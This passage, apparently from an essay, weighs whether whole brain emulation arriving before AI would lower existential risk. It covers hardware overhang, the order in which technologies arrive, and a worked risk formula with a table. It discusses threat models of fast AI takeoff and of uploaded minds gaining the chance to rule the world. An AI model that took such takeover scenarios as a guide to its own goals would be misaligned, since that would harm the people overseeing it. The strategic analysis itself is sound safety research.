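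Emulations need more hardware than AI, which makes them safer in this argument but also makes the later overhang larger. If they needed as little hardware as AI, one project could run huge numbers of them at once, and p₁ would be higher, but AI would have no efficiency gap to exploit when it arrived. Sandberg was comparing a future that begins with emulations to one that begins with AI, and the message doesn't discuss what happens when the emulations build AI themselves. According to Salamon, emulation isn't a stable end state. If human researchers can design AI, emulated ones can do it faster, so the period ends with AI or with a halt to research.

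Sandberg also worried that one person's copies might become a large part of the population, or that a clan of copies might act as a single superorganism. He was replying to the AI researcher Richard Loosemore, who had reached the opposite conclusion because designers can choose an AI's motives but nobody can control those of an unmodified human upload. Bostrom takes a position between theirs. He notes that people can be selfish and cruel, and that even a carefully chosen person might behave differently after becoming superhumanly capable and getting a chance to rule the world.

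A faithful copy would also be hard to guarantee. The memo notes that common drugs and small genetic differences noticeably change how people think and feel. If the model gets the slow changes in synapses slightly wrong, the emulation could be "effectively drunk or insane". Developers of language models can inspect their models' internals and run far more tests on them than anyone has run on a person. The memo gives only a 10% chance that copies of trusted people would provide a safety benefit that isn't available more cheaply.

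Grace, who ran an online reading group on *Superintelligence*, questioned whether emulations would arrive more slowly than AI. In *Superintelligence 27*, her notes on this part of the book, she says there is an unusual reason to expect abrupt progress with emulation. Engineers usually improve a design bit by bit, but people building emulations copy a finished one, so they might go from a model that does nothing useful to a complete human mind when they add the last piece. She also suggests that a conclusion built from so many detailed lines of reasoning may be brittle. The overhang argument may be brittle for the same reason, since it depends on the efficiency gap, the growth of the stock, the delay before AI and the ease of diverting the machines.

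### Which technology arrives last?

The risk also depends on which of emulation's requirements is met last: computing power, scanning or models of how brain cells work. If computing power is last, the first emulations will be slow and expensive, and society will have had years of warning from emulated animals. If the cell models are last, emulation could begin suddenly, with plenty of hardware already available.

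Sandberg's 2014 simulation shows how different these cases could be. It calculated how many emulations a million dollars would run when the technology arrived. If hardware was the last requirement to be met, the number was never more than one. If scanning or neuroscience was last, the number was often below 1,000, but it reached billions in the most extreme quarter of cases. Hardware was last in 56% of the simulated histories that produced emulations, and scanning was last in 8%.

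For similar reasons, Eckersley and Sandberg conclude that emulation is probably safer if it comes sooner, while processors are slower. Bostrom argues in a note that investment in emulation usually won't change whether it arrives before AI. It will only bring emulation forward, which reduces the hardware overhang but also leaves less time to prepare.

This is true of the overhang when emulations arrive, but the overhang when AI arrives could get larger. If emulations came ten years sooner and AI came when it would have anyway, the emulation economy would have ten more years to build machines. A policy that lowered p₁ could therefore raise p₂. The effect would be weaker if emulated researchers brought AI forward too.

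People who want to influence the order also disagree about what to fund. Hanson would speed up cell modelling most and scanning less, and would weakly prefer to delay computing so that it matures last. Bostrom prefers to support scanning, because if it is easy, the first emulations can be based on many different people and hardware is more likely to be the bottleneck, which would slow the takeoff. He is wary of cell modelling because it could lead to neuromorphic AI, which borrows parts of the brain's design without copying any particular person. Its makers might not understand how it worked, and it wouldn't have human motives by default.

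*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* develops this worry, arguing that completing an emulation would be very good. Solving between 5% and 95% of the problem, however, would be quite bad in its view, because partial results would speed up AI. Carboncopies' *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety* reports a discussion in which Sandberg and Randal Koene concluded that emulation research might not help AI very much, since it doesn't have to reveal the brain's algorithms. If the pessimists are right, neuromorphic AI would arrive before an emulation economy, and the world would never build the hardware for emulations.

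Timing also limits how far the overhang argument applies to Bostrom's advice. He says a push for emulation can change the order only if the two technologies would have arrived at about the same time, with AI slightly ahead. In that case AI would probably follow soon after emulations, before anyone had built much hardware for them. A large stock of hardware would build up only under lasting restrictions on AI, which are now also the main way emulation could come first.

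### How much safer does AI have to become?

Call the risk of going straight to AI q. Emulation first is safer if p₁ + (1 − p₁)p₂ is less than q, which means:

p₂ < (q − p₁) / (1 − p₁)

If q is 20% and the arrival of emulations carries a 5% risk, the later arrival of AI must carry a risk below 15.8%. If emulations carry a 10% risk, the limit falls to 11.1%. The table gives the limit for other illustrative values of q.

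| Risk of going straight to AI (q) | Highest acceptable p₂ if p₁ is 5% | Highest acceptable p₂ if p₁ is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.3% | 0% |
| 20% | 15.8% | 11.1% |
| 50% | 47.4% | 44.4% |
| 80% | 78.9% | 77.8% |

If the arrival of emulations carried a risk of only 5%, someone who puts q at 10% would still need emulations to cut the risk from AI almost in half, while someone who puts q at 80% would need a cut of just over one percentage point. This is why Bostrom says emulation first should appeal mainly to pessimists. The formula leaves out other dangers between the two transitions, such as war, and a long emulation era would add to those.

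Now suppose that, without the extra hardware, emulations' preparation and oversight would halve the risk from AI, from 20% to 10%. The overhang would have to double that reduced risk to overturn Bostrom's claim that AI would be less risky after emulation. A smaller increase would make emulation first the more dangerous order overall. It would take an increase of 58% if p₁ were 5%, or 11% if p₁ were 10%.

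The overhang would have to raise the risk by more to change a pessimist's judgement. If q is 50% and emulations halve it, the increase would have to be 90% or 78% to make emulation first the worse choice. Many pessimists also expect a very fast takeoff in any case, and extra hardware adds little danger to a takeoff that is already too fast to react to. The overhang adds the most danger if AI would otherwise have arrived gradually, but someone who expects that probably had little reason to want emulation first.

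The overhang weakens Bostrom's claim that AI would be less explosive after emulation more than it weakens his claim that AI would be less risky. He expected a gentler takeoff because emulations would be fast and numerous, but if AI used hardware much more efficiently, it could overtake them on a small fraction of their own machines. However, he gave that consideration little weight. His better reasons for expecting less risk were that the people in charge might be exceptionally able and might have time to prepare. Those advantages could survive an overhang if one careful project or government controlled most of the hardware, since it could let AI onto the machines a few at a time. If thousands of competing owners held the hardware, each could earn hundreds of times more by switching to AI, and the emulations would have to finish their preparations before the first owner switched.
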